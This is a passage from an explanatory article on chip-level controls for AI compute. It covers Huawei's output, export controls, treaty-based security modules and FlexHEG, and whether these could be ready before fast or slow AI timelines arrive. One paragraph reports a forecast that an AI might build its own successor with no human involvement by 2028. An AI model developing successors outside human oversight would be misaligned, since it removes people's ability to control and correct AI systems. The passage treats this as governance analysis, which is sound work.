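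These figures are small globally but large inside China. In 2025 alone, Huawei produced nearly as much computing power as smugglers are thought to have brought into the country in all the years up to then. Even a perfect location check on every American chip would not affect Huawei's own chips. However, recent export controls have restricted the imported memory and TSMC-made chips that Huawei relied on, which constrains its output. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had only 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

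Unlike an export rule, a treaty that included China would require Chinese chipmakers to add an equivalent feature, and their design schedules would determine when Chinese computing power came under the agreement. Epoch AI's sales figures don't show how long that would take, and Chinese companies may have less capacity to redesign their chips while they are struggling to make enough of the existing ones.

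### Setting the delay beside forecasts of AI progress

Whether 2030 or 2031 is soon enough depends on how fast AI advances, and experts disagree widely on that. One of the faster forecasts came in May 2026 from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to The Decoder, he sees a roughly 60% chance that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a much slower forecast. The median expert on its panel expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute's demanding definition requires AI to outperform a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The two forecasts are about different events, so both could be right.

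If Clark is right, a security module that first ships in January 2030 will be at least a year late. A design could reach most computing power by the end of 2028 only if it were completed in about a year and every maker adopted it at once. Governments preparing for Clark to be right would have to rely mainly on firmware, equipment fitted around existing chips, and inspections. Hardware built into the chip can no longer be ready for large-scale use by 2027, the date Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to meet. They wanted it by then because companies planned to build many data centres before 2030 and might still be using them for advanced AI years later.

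The slower forecast leaves time for several new architectures and for all of today's chips to wear out. Chipmakers could test each stage of CNAS's plan before starting the next. Waiting would still be risky. Ansari warns that hardware rules are practical only while a few companies in a few countries make the most advanced chips, and that this period may last no longer than the research and rollout would take. If Chinese manufacturing catches up in the meantime, a module that could have covered nearly all new computing power in 2030 might cover far less of it in 2040.
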